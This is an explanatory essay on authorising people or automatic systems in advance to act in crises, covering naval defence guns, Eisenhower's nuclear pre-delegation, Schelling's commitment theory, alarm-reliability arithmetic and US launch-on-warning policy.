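# Handing crisis decisions to automatic systems in advance

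## Why a decision is made before the crisis

Pre-delegation means authorizing a person or system before a crisis to act during it under stated conditions, without a further order. Governments, armed forces and trading firms do this mostly because they expect to have too little time to decide during the crisis, or nobody able to decide. Some warships carry a gun that detects an incoming missile by radar and fires by itself, because the missile may be seconds away and a sailor would be too slow. A US president who hears that nuclear missiles are coming may have minutes to decide how to respond, and no machine makes that decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) notes that the president alone can order a launch, must work under intense time pressure, and could be a target of the attack.

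Both decisions must be made quickly, so speed alone can't explain why navies automated one and the United States kept a person in charge of the other. In what follows, the trigger condition is the facts or sensor readings required before a person or system may use authority given in advance. Decision time is the minutes or seconds left for judgement between detection and the point when action becomes useless or impossible.

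### Who or what gets the authority

The oldest arrangement is to give authority to a subordinate. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017) that, before radio, naval commanders sailed with orders on what their government expected of them while they were out of reach. The captain had authority to act and was expected to use his own judgment, which is both the strength of the arrangement and its weakness. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person acting on delegated authority may not reach the decision a president would have reached after consulting others.

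With a fixed rule, people make the judgment before the crisis. A stock exchange's circuit breaker, for example, halts trading when prices move by an amount chosen in advance, so nobody has to decide on the day. The rule applies in every case that meets its conditions, including cases nobody foresaw when it was written.

The ship's gun needs something more, because "an incoming missile" is a conclusion and no instrument reads it off directly. Software has to infer it from a radar track's speed, height and heading, and it can infer wrongly. So here a machine judges the situation, within limits that its designers set. (The line between a rule and a judgement blurs easily. "If the capital has gone" looks like a fixed rule on paper, but somebody or something still has to establish that the capital has gone.)

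Time pressure can push an organisation to rely on a machine instead of a trusted subordinate. Feaver and Geers see this in the defence of computer networks, where the damage often comes before a commander has collected any evidence. Giving the commander permission in advance doesn't help in those cases, so the organisation would need to authorise an automatic response instead. Feaver and Geers also argue against hurrying, because many intrusions move at human speed through a long series of steps, and a defender can catch them at any step.

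Military writers usually classify these arrangements by the person's role. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a system with a human "on the loop" acts unless that person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds "out of the loop" for weapons that, once someone has activated them, select and engage targets without further human action. US policy prohibits none of these, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has said that "appropriate" is flexible.

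The Pentagon directive behind that phrase also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. But according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend installations and their personnel against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more missiles at once than the defenders could otherwise handle. Weapons that defend vehicles and vessels with people aboard get similar treatment, which more or less exempts the ship's gun. The directive may change, since CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

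A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, objects to the loop terms altogether because they imply continuous human oversight, which even ordinary weapons lack. The objection has some force here. A sailor who can override a gun, but has only two or three seconds to notice that he should, has little real control over it. The more important decision is to switch the gun on, which somebody made earlier, with more time.

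Designers also choose what a system does when it loses contact or function. A fail-safe system stops, while a fail-deadly one acts. An older version of the same Department of Defense directive contains a fail-safe rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. If communications are lost, the weapon may not engage targets that an operator had not already selected. The best-known design that leans toward fail-deadly is the Soviet Perimeter system, whose builders wanted a launch order to get out even after the leadership had died.

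Nuclear planners want weapons that always work on command and never work otherwise. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* calls this the always/never problem, after Feaver. Feaver and Geers add the demand that civilians keep firm control, and they show why pre-delegation strains it. An officer who is to launch after all contact with the president has failed must already hold everything that a legitimate order requires, with no coded lock in the way. The officer could therefore also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. Pre-delegation makes it more certain that the weapons will work on command, but it relies on the officer not to order an unauthorised launch.

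### Three motives

The most obvious reason to decide in advance is a lack of time during the crisis. This clearly applies to the ship's gun, where a late shot is useless, but less clearly to a president. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) lists situations in which the United States might gain from using nuclear weapons promptly. For example, it might have a chance to limit an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy uses them, or it might risk losing its own forces or command system. Some of these situations leave hours or days to act, others only minutes. But according to the study, a president can always choose to wait and gather more information. The time limit therefore applies only to the option of prompt use. How much a country loses when that option lapses depends on what else it has, which it can change in peacetime.

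Decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order a response, is a different worry, because extra time to decide doesn't help if the president is dead. Feaver and Geers consider the alternatives to advance authority and find them all inadequate. Constitutional succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet. It is cumbersome, a nuclear attack might kill most of those people together, and few of them would know the war plans. Letting command pass automatically down the military chain is legally shaky, and it could produce several "presidents" at once as communication links failed and came back. Hardening those links against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive. They call pre-delegation "essentially free" by comparison, which is true of the budget, but they acknowledge a page later that it increases the risk of a launch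 that nobody at the top wanted.

The remaining motive is to make a threat believable by giving up the power to withdraw it. A government might want to do this even if it had plenty of time to decide and its leaders were alive and able to act.

Each motive requires a different kind of system. A navy that is short of time can keep its gun's settings secret and switch the gun off whenever it likes. A government afraid of decapitation wants its authority back as soon as the president can be reached, and Feaver and Geers count that among the merits of pre-delegation, though they doubt that anyone could manage it smoothly in a fast crisis. Such a government also has reason to publish only part of the arrangement, because some knowledge of it deters an enemy but too much shows the enemy how to defeat it. A government that wants to be believed needs the enemy to know about the arrangement and must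 be unable to take the authority back.

### Giving up the power to withdraw

Giving up options can help a negotiator because, as Schelling argues, the power to constrain an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house buyer would pay up to $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that $16,000 is his limit would gain him nothing, because the seller knows he would pay more. So he signs an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

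The seller has to know about the buyer's bet, or the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The third party also has to be hard to reach, because otherwise the seller can pay him a little to release the buyer from the bet. Likewise, an automatic military response deters nobody if it is secret, and if a leader can cancel it by telephone, the enemy has a reason to bargain for the cancellation.

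This reasoning applies naturally to nuclear threats, because retaliating after an attack brings nobody back, and an enemy may count on a sane leader to see that. Schelling discusses two ways to make the threat more believable. One is to pass the decision to somebody whose resolve is less in doubt, which he reports as an argument people made at the time for giving nuclear weapons to European governments. The other is to give up control over one's own future actions and make the response automatic. He admits that this idea is hard to accept, but defends it as valid in certain circumstances. Later researchers have tested experimentally whether people do find automated threats more believable.

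Giving up control in advance is dangerous because both sides can do it. Schelling describes striking Japanese railway workers who sat down on the tracks. He suggests that the engine driver should set the throttle to slow, climb down where everyone can see him, and let the train roll on. The strikers were relying on his ability to brake, which he has now given up. They can respond by chaining themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but this works only if the driver hears about it before he jumps. If he hears too late, both threats are credible and the train runs the strikers over.

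### Hurrying because the other side might

Advance decisions also change what the other side fears. Schelling studied this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation, a US defence research institute, and reprinted in the 1960 book. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

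Schelling tried to model how fear of a surprise attack could feed on itself, and at first he failed. He gave each side a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both do, 0.5 for a successful surprise and −0.5 for suffering one, so that peace was the best result for everyone. Then he added a known chance that each side attacks anyway, through madness or accident. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, each still does better by holding back (an average payoff of 0.64, against 0.4 for attacking). If that chance is 80 per cent on one side, the other side does better by striking first. The dangerous side can work this out, so it strikes too. The fear doesn't build up gradually in this model, because calm players who know the odds leave each other alone unless the basic danger is enough to set off an attack at once.

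The spiral appears when growing fear gradually makes an attack more likely. This can happen with a nervous man holding a gun or with a warning system, which Schelling called the "rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness". A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly adjust its system to miss fewer attacks, but this causes more false alarms and makes the government more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival sees this and makes the same adjustment, so the spiral can occur without anyone panicking or being unreasonable.

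*Arms and Influence* (1966) gives a historical example of the same mechanism, the European powers' mobilisation by railway in 1914. Each army gained by reaching the frontier first, the timetables were very hard to stop once they were running, and a country's preparations for war looked to its neighbours like the start of one. However, Gavin reports in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that more recent scholarship has challenged the idea that strict mobilisation schedules caused the First World War. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence that it has started a war.

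Schelling's remedy was to buy forces that a country doesn't have to use in a hurry. A country can protect its power to retaliate by getting warning early enough to launch, or by putting its missiles in submarines and hardened silos that can survive the attack. Money spent on one is not available for the other. A country that depends on warning must choose, when the warning is doubtful, between risking a war over a false alarm and risking the loss of its forces. If its forces can survive an attack, it can take a few minutes to check. Its rival, knowing this, can be calmer too, and both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Fear can do harm even when it is unfounded. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that worries about advanced AI locating an enemy's submarines might make states quick to fire, even if AI could not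 locate them.

### How sure is sure enough

Whoever writes a trigger condition is choosing, knowingly or not, how likely an attack must be before the response goes ahead. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B what acting in time saves if it is, and C the harm of acting if it is not. Acting saves B with probability p and does harm C with probability 1 − p. On average it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

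p > C / (B + C)

In a footnote, Schelling states the same rule as odds, which is to hold back while p/(1 − p) is less than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

For the ship's gun, B is the ship and its crew, and C is usually some wasted ammunition. If B is 1,000 times C, the gun should fire whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. But if an airliner or a friendly aircraft is in range, C may be as large as B, and the gun should wait until an attack is more likely than not.

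For a nuclear launch, C is instead larger than B. C is a nuclear war started over a false alarm. B is smaller than it looks, because firing on a warning does not stop the warheads already in flight. It saves the missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, along with whatever good they could still do, such as destroying enemy missiles not yet launched. People who favour a quick launch tend to value that last benefit highly, which explains much of the disagreement. If C is 1,000 times B, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. Submarines that can survive the attack reduce B and raise the threshold further, so Schelling's argument for such forces follows from the formula.

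The formula also shows why a threat to retaliate is hard to believe. Suppose the attack is certain and has already done its damage, so retaliation saves nothing. B is then zero and the threshold is 1, which no probability can exceed, so a leader who followed the rule would never fire. An automatic response appeals to some strategists because it would carry out the threat even then.

### What an alarm is worth

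People are bad at guessing the remaining term, p. In an invented example, the chance of an attack on a tense day is 1 in 10,000. A sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9 per cent, but people may conclude that it is almost certain because the sensor is almost always right.

Over a million such days, an attack comes on 100, and the sensor catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 days produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 1,100 alarms are real, so the chance that this one is real is about 9 per cent. That is easily high enough to justify firing the gun on an empty sea, but far too low for a president to order a launch.

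Suppose that a second sensor of the same quality, independent of the first, also reports an attack. It will confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but repeat only about 1 of the 1,000 false alarms, so the chance of an attack is now about 99 per cent. That is enough to justify a launch for someone who thinks a mistaken launch is 50 times as bad as a missed one, and who therefore requires 98 per cent, but not for someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad.

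But the two sensors may share a fault, perhaps in software that both of them run. If that fault makes the second sensor repeat 5 per cent of the first one's false alarms, there will be 50 false confirmations beside the 98 real ones, and the share of confirmations that are real drops to about 66 per cent. Each sensor can still have the same individual record as before, one false alarm in 1,000 days, so engineers who test them one at a time will not find the problem.

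The initial estimate of the chance of an attack matters just as much, and sensors can't provide it. On a quiet day, when that chance is 1 in a million, two fully independent alarms raise it only to about 50 per cent. An officer on duty can take into account that relations are good and that nobody has any reason to attack this week. A rule to respond when both sensors agree will trigger a response on quiet and tense days alike, unless the people who wrote it found some way to include political conditions.

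## Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons

Since 1948, US policy has left the decision to use a nuclear weapon to the president. Harry Truman, who set that policy, did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one, as Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, kept the policy but made exceptions to it in advance. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no quick way to get an order from the president to the forces. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would not "use every weapon at hand".

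### Nuclear weapons against bombers

The first exception covered air defence over the United States. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time struggled to hit fast, high-flying bombers, and a nuclear warhead could destroy one without a direct hit. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament of American air defence, with "advance authority" to use them instantly. The panel thought that the time after radar picked up a raid would be too short and hectic for anyone to get the president's permission, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). (The Archive is a private research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified papers.)

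The panel also thought that using the weapons would do little harm on the ground. The warheads were fairly small and would explode high up, and all of them together would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb. In the threshold formula, C was low and B might be a city. In July 1957 an Air Force publicity officer arranged for five Air Force officers, all volunteers, to stand in the Nevada desert while a nuclear air defence rocket, the Genie, exploded 18,000 feet above them.

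Eisenhower signed the authorisation on 18 or 19 April 1956 (the records differ), and the military issued detailed rules for it that December. The authorisation was secret, but in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told a news magazine that Eisenhower had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". He added that his officers would probably be on the telephone to people when the weapon went off. Few people noticed the remark until the *New York Times* reported it a year later.

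The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed that air defence forces had armed themselves on the assumption that their advance permission to use nuclear weapons would hold. General John Gerhart, who by then commanded North American air defence, was moving Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles to Florida, where the rules allowed only conventional explosives. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether those rules overrode his standing authority, and reminded them that most Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads. The Chiefs decided that forces in Florida would stay non-nuclear unless events elsewhere pointed to an attack. An officer in their war room then had to ask whether Gerhart was right about the warheads, and learned that he was mostly right, though 34 sites had two conventional ones each. The battalion bound for Florida had 72, but if the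 Chiefs had withdrawn the nuclear permission across the country that week, most batteries would have had almost nothing to fire.

### The instructions of 1959

Eisenhower also wanted an arrangement in case a surprise attack killed him or cut him off. He approved guidelines in May 1957 and spent more than two years on detailed instructions, which the Joint Chiefs sent out around December 1959. The recipients included the heads of European Command, Atlantic Command and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles.

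The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allows commanders to "expend" nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances" clearly rules out a decision by the president or a successor. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States has stricter conditions. The attack must have occurred, the commander must have authenticated it by procedures that the president approved, and it must be impossible to communicate with the Joint Chiefs. The authority lapses as soon as anyone can reach the president or a successor. Each commander must also ensure that nobody assumes this authority "through accident or misinformation".

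A commander's freedom to use nuclear weapons depended on the target. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the terms for President Johnson in 1964, when they were still basically the same as in 1959. A senior commander could use the weapons without consulting anyone against bombers in the upper atmosphere, or against a submarine about to launch missiles at the United States. If Soviet forces attacked the country itself or American forces abroad, he first had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as he could while preserving his command. If he failed, and the attack was on the United States, the head of SAC would order an attack on Soviet territory. A commander overseas could use nuclear weapons against the forces attacking him, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. The National Security Archive sees this as an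 effort to keep a clash in Europe from automatically setting off a major nuclear war.

The permission also excluded "minor" incidents and covered attacks on forces abroad only if they hit "major" forces and were evidently meant to put them out of action, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a February 1957 draft that also limited commanders to the weapons and military targets they needed and required an immediate report to the president.

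Commanders could also use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on American forces abroad. As Burr points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), if Warsaw Pact troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it fit NATO's plans at the time, which called for using nuclear weapons early in any big war in central Europe.

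Eisenhower edited the drafts closely. In June 1958 he said that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and wanted each to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. That December he objected to any commander passing the authority to a subordinate, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without specific presidential approval.

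Censors still withhold much of the text. They have cut several whole pages and most of the operational limits from the SAC memorandum, and have removed even the subject line from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. A Defense Department official apparently objected to full release in 2001 because some passages related to war plans still in effect. The most serious omission is the procedure SAC was to use to authenticate an attack, because the safety of the whole arrangement depended on it.

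### Silence in the Pacific

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the surviving text for the Atlantic, required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible.

The strength of that evidence depends on how often communications fail for other reasons. In 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, studied nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific. According to GPAX's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, Ellsberg found that Eisenhower's delegation of authority to theatre commanders applied when they lost communications with Washington, which happened every day in the Pacific. The theatre commanders had in turn delegated the authority to their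 subordinates.

Ellsberg's best-known example is an Air Force major at Kunsan in South Korea. Ellsberg told reporters in 1977 that the major had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and felt that he could order them to their targets in Russia and China (*Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Papers Past). According to *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, one such bomb had half the explosive power of all the bombs of the Second World War. A review of Ellsberg's memoir on Mal Warwick on Books suggests that the major might have given the order if an atmospheric disturbance had cut his communications and he had assumed that the Soviet Union had attacked other American bases.

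On the tense day in the earlier example, the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. If an attack would certainly cut the link, but the link also fails every second day for ordinary reasons, then a dead link raises that chance only to about 1 in 5,000. If the link fails every day, the major learns nothing from the silence. The Atlantic rule was far safer because every means of communication had to fail together, but a condition like that is easily lost when one officer passes his authority to another by word of mouth.

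The story rests mainly on Ellsberg's account. The major who believed he could launch may have been wrong about his orders, and he was certainly not one of the six or seven people Eisenhower wanted to read them. Even if he was wrong, his belief might have been enough for a launch, because the bombs of the time had no coded locks. Papers from 1968 do confirm that the Pacific commander held advance authority and that arrangements existed for passing it on if he was unavailable.

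### Kennedy, Johnson and Furtherance

Burr notes in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020) that Eisenhower's staff secretary showed John F. Kennedy the book of advance authorisations the day before Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961. Eleven days later Bundy warned Kennedy that an officer in the field could "start the thermonuclear holocaust" by himself if Soviet forces made a big enough move while the president was out of contact. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

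Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had turned against Eisenhower's advance permission by January 1963. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and he concluded that only the president should decide. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) records that he nevertheless recommended an updated version to Johnson in March 1964. Johnson approved it. When Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in that year's election, raised the subject, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to correct the record, but Johnson didn't.

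By then the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. According to a military aide's notes of a briefing for Johnson, the power would pass from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara. The vice presidency was vacant in 1964, and by law the Speaker of the House, not McNamara, was next in line. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012), Burr thinks the officials were following the military chain of command, in which the secretary of defense comes directly after the president.

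At a White House meeting on 14 October 1968, the new secretary of defense, Clark Clifford, described the existing terms of Furtherance as instructions for releasing nuclear weapons if the president "has been killed or cannot be found", according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). The instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if anyone attacked the United States. Clifford proposed that the response could be limited and could go to only one country, because the attack might be small or accidental. He also proposed answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, told Johnson of the old instructions, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

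The notes confirm the full response against both countries, but they do not use the word "automatic", which comes from the Archive's commentary. A commander would still have had to give the order. The notes are also hard to reconcile with the 1959 text, which authorised retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible". The most likely explanation is the war plan that the commander would have followed. Under the first plan, in 1960, the United States would have struck China along with the Soviet Union whether or not China had done anything. A later version let the president spare a country, but apparently nobody had told the commanders to do the same if they were acting without him. Historians can't settle the point while the 1964 instructions remain almost entirely blacked out.

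### A general in the air

Advance authority is useless if the attack kills the person who holds it or cuts him off from the forces. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) reports that by 1953 it was increasingly doubtful that the country's leaders would survive a surprise attack. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* reports that later top-secret studies concluded that warning time might shrink to seven minutes and that nuclear explosions could destroy the president's helicopter and his airborne command post.

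SAC kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air at all times from February 1961 until 1990, so that a general and a small staff would be out of reach of an attack. It was named for its job of mirroring the command post on the ground. If an attack destroyed SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, the general could take over the surviving forces, and from 1967 his crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio. The 1968 Furtherance papers provided for the SAC commander's "personal authority" to pass to somebody else if he was unavailable, and the general in the air was an obvious candidate.

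The Emergency Rocket Communications System was designed to send launch orders when other communication links had failed. Strategic Air Command fitted a few missiles with radio transmitters in place of warheads. A crew would record a short launch order and fire the missile, which would broadcast the order over a wide area during its flight. A person still had to give the order, and the crews who received it had to check it and act on it. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the Soviet Perimeter system used similar rockets to fire missiles without any local crew. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, called the American system its country's own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority".

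### What a person adds

Supporters of pre-delegation argued that it assured retaliation, so the Soviet Union would gain nothing by killing the president. A less obvious argument is that it restrained commanders. An officer under attack who had nuclear weapons but no orders might well use them, as Eisenhower imagined in 1956. Written instructions specified which attacks were too small to answer with nuclear weapons, which targets he could not hit and whom he had to call first. That is a good argument for having instructions, but it doesn't justify everything Eisenhower put in them. He could have forbidden a nuclear response to a conventional attack, as Johnson later did.

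Critics worried about mistakes and about the commanders who held the authority. In an interview transcript published by the National Security Archive, the strategist William Kaufmann said that he and others found General Thomas Power, who ran SAC when the 1959 instructions went out, "a rather strange individual" for that command. No commander ever used the authority, but the United States never suffered the kind of attack it was meant for, so its disuse is little evidence of how well the safeguards would have worked.

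A human delegate can look for evidence that the instructions don't mention. If the line to Washington goes dead, he can call another base, ask whether anyone has detected an explosion, and wait. He may decide that a single explosion was an accident. He can also send bombers and then recall them. The Atlantic instructions directed the commander to warn his crews of a possible recall. A system following a fixed rule can do these things only if the rule's authors anticipated them.

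The main reason for putting a person in charge instead of an automatic system is that a person can use judgement. The old Furtherance orders wasted much of this advantage by prescribing one response, against two countries, regardless of who had attacked. The 1968 revision gave the commander back some freedom to use judgement, but the same kind of freedom let a major at Kunsan persuade himself that he could start a war.

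### How long it lasted

Blair wrote in 1993 that versions of these arrangements had existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s and presumably still did. Knight-Boyle says that presidents narrowed them over the years and finally abolished them. The North American air defence commander seems to have held the last formal authority, which ended in 1992. The Air Force and Army had retired their last nuclear air defence weapons in 1986, so if both dates are right, the permission lasted six years longer than the weapons. Burr, however, wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether pre-delegation still existed in some form.

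General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better technology had also reduced the benefits. With early-warning systems, faster communications and missiles that could launch from their silos almost at once, a president could hope to give the order himself before the warheads arrived, if he decided within minutes.

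## Launch on warning in the United States

Launching on warning means ordering a nuclear response after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. The United States wrote this option into its nuclear war plan in 1979 and has kept it since. Only the president can order the launch, but officers and engineers decide beforehand what counts as an attack and what the missiles would hit.

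### From bombers to silos

Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and be called back if it proves false. In 1958 Eisenhower approved a system under which SAC could send them to waiting points in the Arctic, where they would circle until they received an order to attack or go home (Burr, *Launch on Warning*, 2001). Missiles cannot be recalled after launch, and in July 1960 the planning staff of the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever fire them on the evidence of a warning system alone. The staff preferred a network of alarms that would report actual nuclear explosions.

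Others were keener on launch on warning. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientific adviser, told Eisenhower that infrared sensors might detect Soviet missiles as they took off, in time for the United States to fire its own before losing them. The Air Force wanted satellites that could do this. According to a witness, McNamara was furious when a general told him that the satellites would make launch on warning possible. He replied that the country would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles instead. The Minuteman was then a new missile, kept in an underground silo, and the Air Force told Kennedy that a group of 20 could take off within 30 seconds. In August 1962 McNamara turned the satellites down, partly because early warning was less important with hardened silos, which fit Schelling's remedy of a force that could survive an attack.

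That answer looked weaker by 1970. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would fit its large SS-9 missile with several accurate warheads and use them to destroy the silos. Infrared satellites had also become practical, and they gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, compared with about 15 from the older radars. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a White House analyst reported in 1969 that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, while the new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year.

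Paul Nitze, a veteran official then helping to negotiate arms limits with the Soviet Union, said in 1970 that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. He also thought that vulnerable silos might force the United States to do it, unless it moved its missiles to sea or acquired the means to strike first. Harold Brown, a fellow negotiator who later became secretary of defense, thought that the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. Missile crews were already rehearsing launch on warning, and Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, says he practised it a hundred times.

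On 1 October 1979, planners added a formal option for a Minuteman-only attack to the war plan. Brown's department described it as an "interim measure" to strengthen deterrence, and no substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable. In the 1980s planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarines. Officials called it "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs defined as a launch after warning and before the first impact. It was therefore launch on warning, although "launch under attack" strictly means firing after the first warheads have exploded but while the attack continues.

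### Thirty minutes

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the warning system, describe in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* how the system would use that time. Satellites should detect the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch, and ground radars then detect the missiles themselves. Satellites and radars are largely independent because they rely on different physical effects.

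The radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, so on a 30-minute flight they would confirm the attack at about minute 15. The missiles also need time to get away. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) puts the minimum launch sequence at five minutes. A 1975 RAND study allowed seven minutes between the president's decision and the missiles' reaching high altitude. The president therefore has to decide by about minute 23 to 25. If he waits for the radars, that leaves eight to ten minutes for officers to assess the data, set up a conference call and brief him, and for him to decide. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes for the decision itself. Acting on the satellites alone would allow about 20 minutes for all of this, but the president would be relying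 on one kind of sensor.

One slow step can use up all the spare time. An early study by the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas allowed 11 minutes for the launch crews to receive, check and carry out the order, and another four to decode messages and transmit the command. On those figures, the president would have to decide at minute 15, just as the radar reports came in. Blair says the study was mistaken and that the crews needed three minutes at most.

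Submar`ine-launched missiles make launch on warning much harder, because they can arrive sooner and destroy the radars and command posts first. In one scenario that Pentagon analysts examined in 1981, only 3.5 minutes passed between the first missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command system. No combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. So two years after the option entered the war plan, it would probably have failed against an attack that began with submarine missiles.

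### What the president is left to decide

Launch on warning is a partial form of pre-delegation. Nothing obliges the president to fire, as Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War*, and no officer can decide for him. But part of the response starts without him. In 1980, a duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC) could, on his own authority, send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines. Once senior officers had joined the conference call, airborne command posts could take off too. These steps were fully pre-delegated, and the case for this was good because crews could reverse them by switching off the engines or landing the aircraft.

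For the missiles, by contrast, the president still makes the decision. Falcone and colleagues write that officers alert the White House when the sensors indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". Meeting that condition brings in the president but does not launch anything. He hears a briefing on options that planners prepared long before, and he has little time to ask for a different one. If he hesitates past minute 25, he can no longer save the silo missiles, whether or not he meant to give up that option.

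Pentagon analysts objected to launch on warning in 1978. The president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They also saw that the plan would not work if the line to the president failed, unless his authority could pass very quickly to a survivor who already understood the warning system. Launch on warning was supposed to let the president decide for himself, but making it reliable would have required him to delegate his authority in advance, as Eisenhower had done.

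Launch on warning also lowered the standard of evidence. Eisenhower's commanders had needed confirmation of an attack before they retaliated, but a president launching on warning would have only data from sensors and computers.

### A simulated attack on live screens

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, deals with odd signals every day. Its duty officers discuss them with their counterparts at SAC, the Pentagon and a reserve centre in Maryland in a call known as a missile display conference. Hart and Goldwater counted about 3,700 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147, roughly two a week, about events that might have threatened North America. A threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, is much rarer, with four in 1979 and 1980. The last stage, a missile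 attack conference, includes the president, and nobody had ever called one.

One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when the screens at all four centres showed a huge Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the apparent attack had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.

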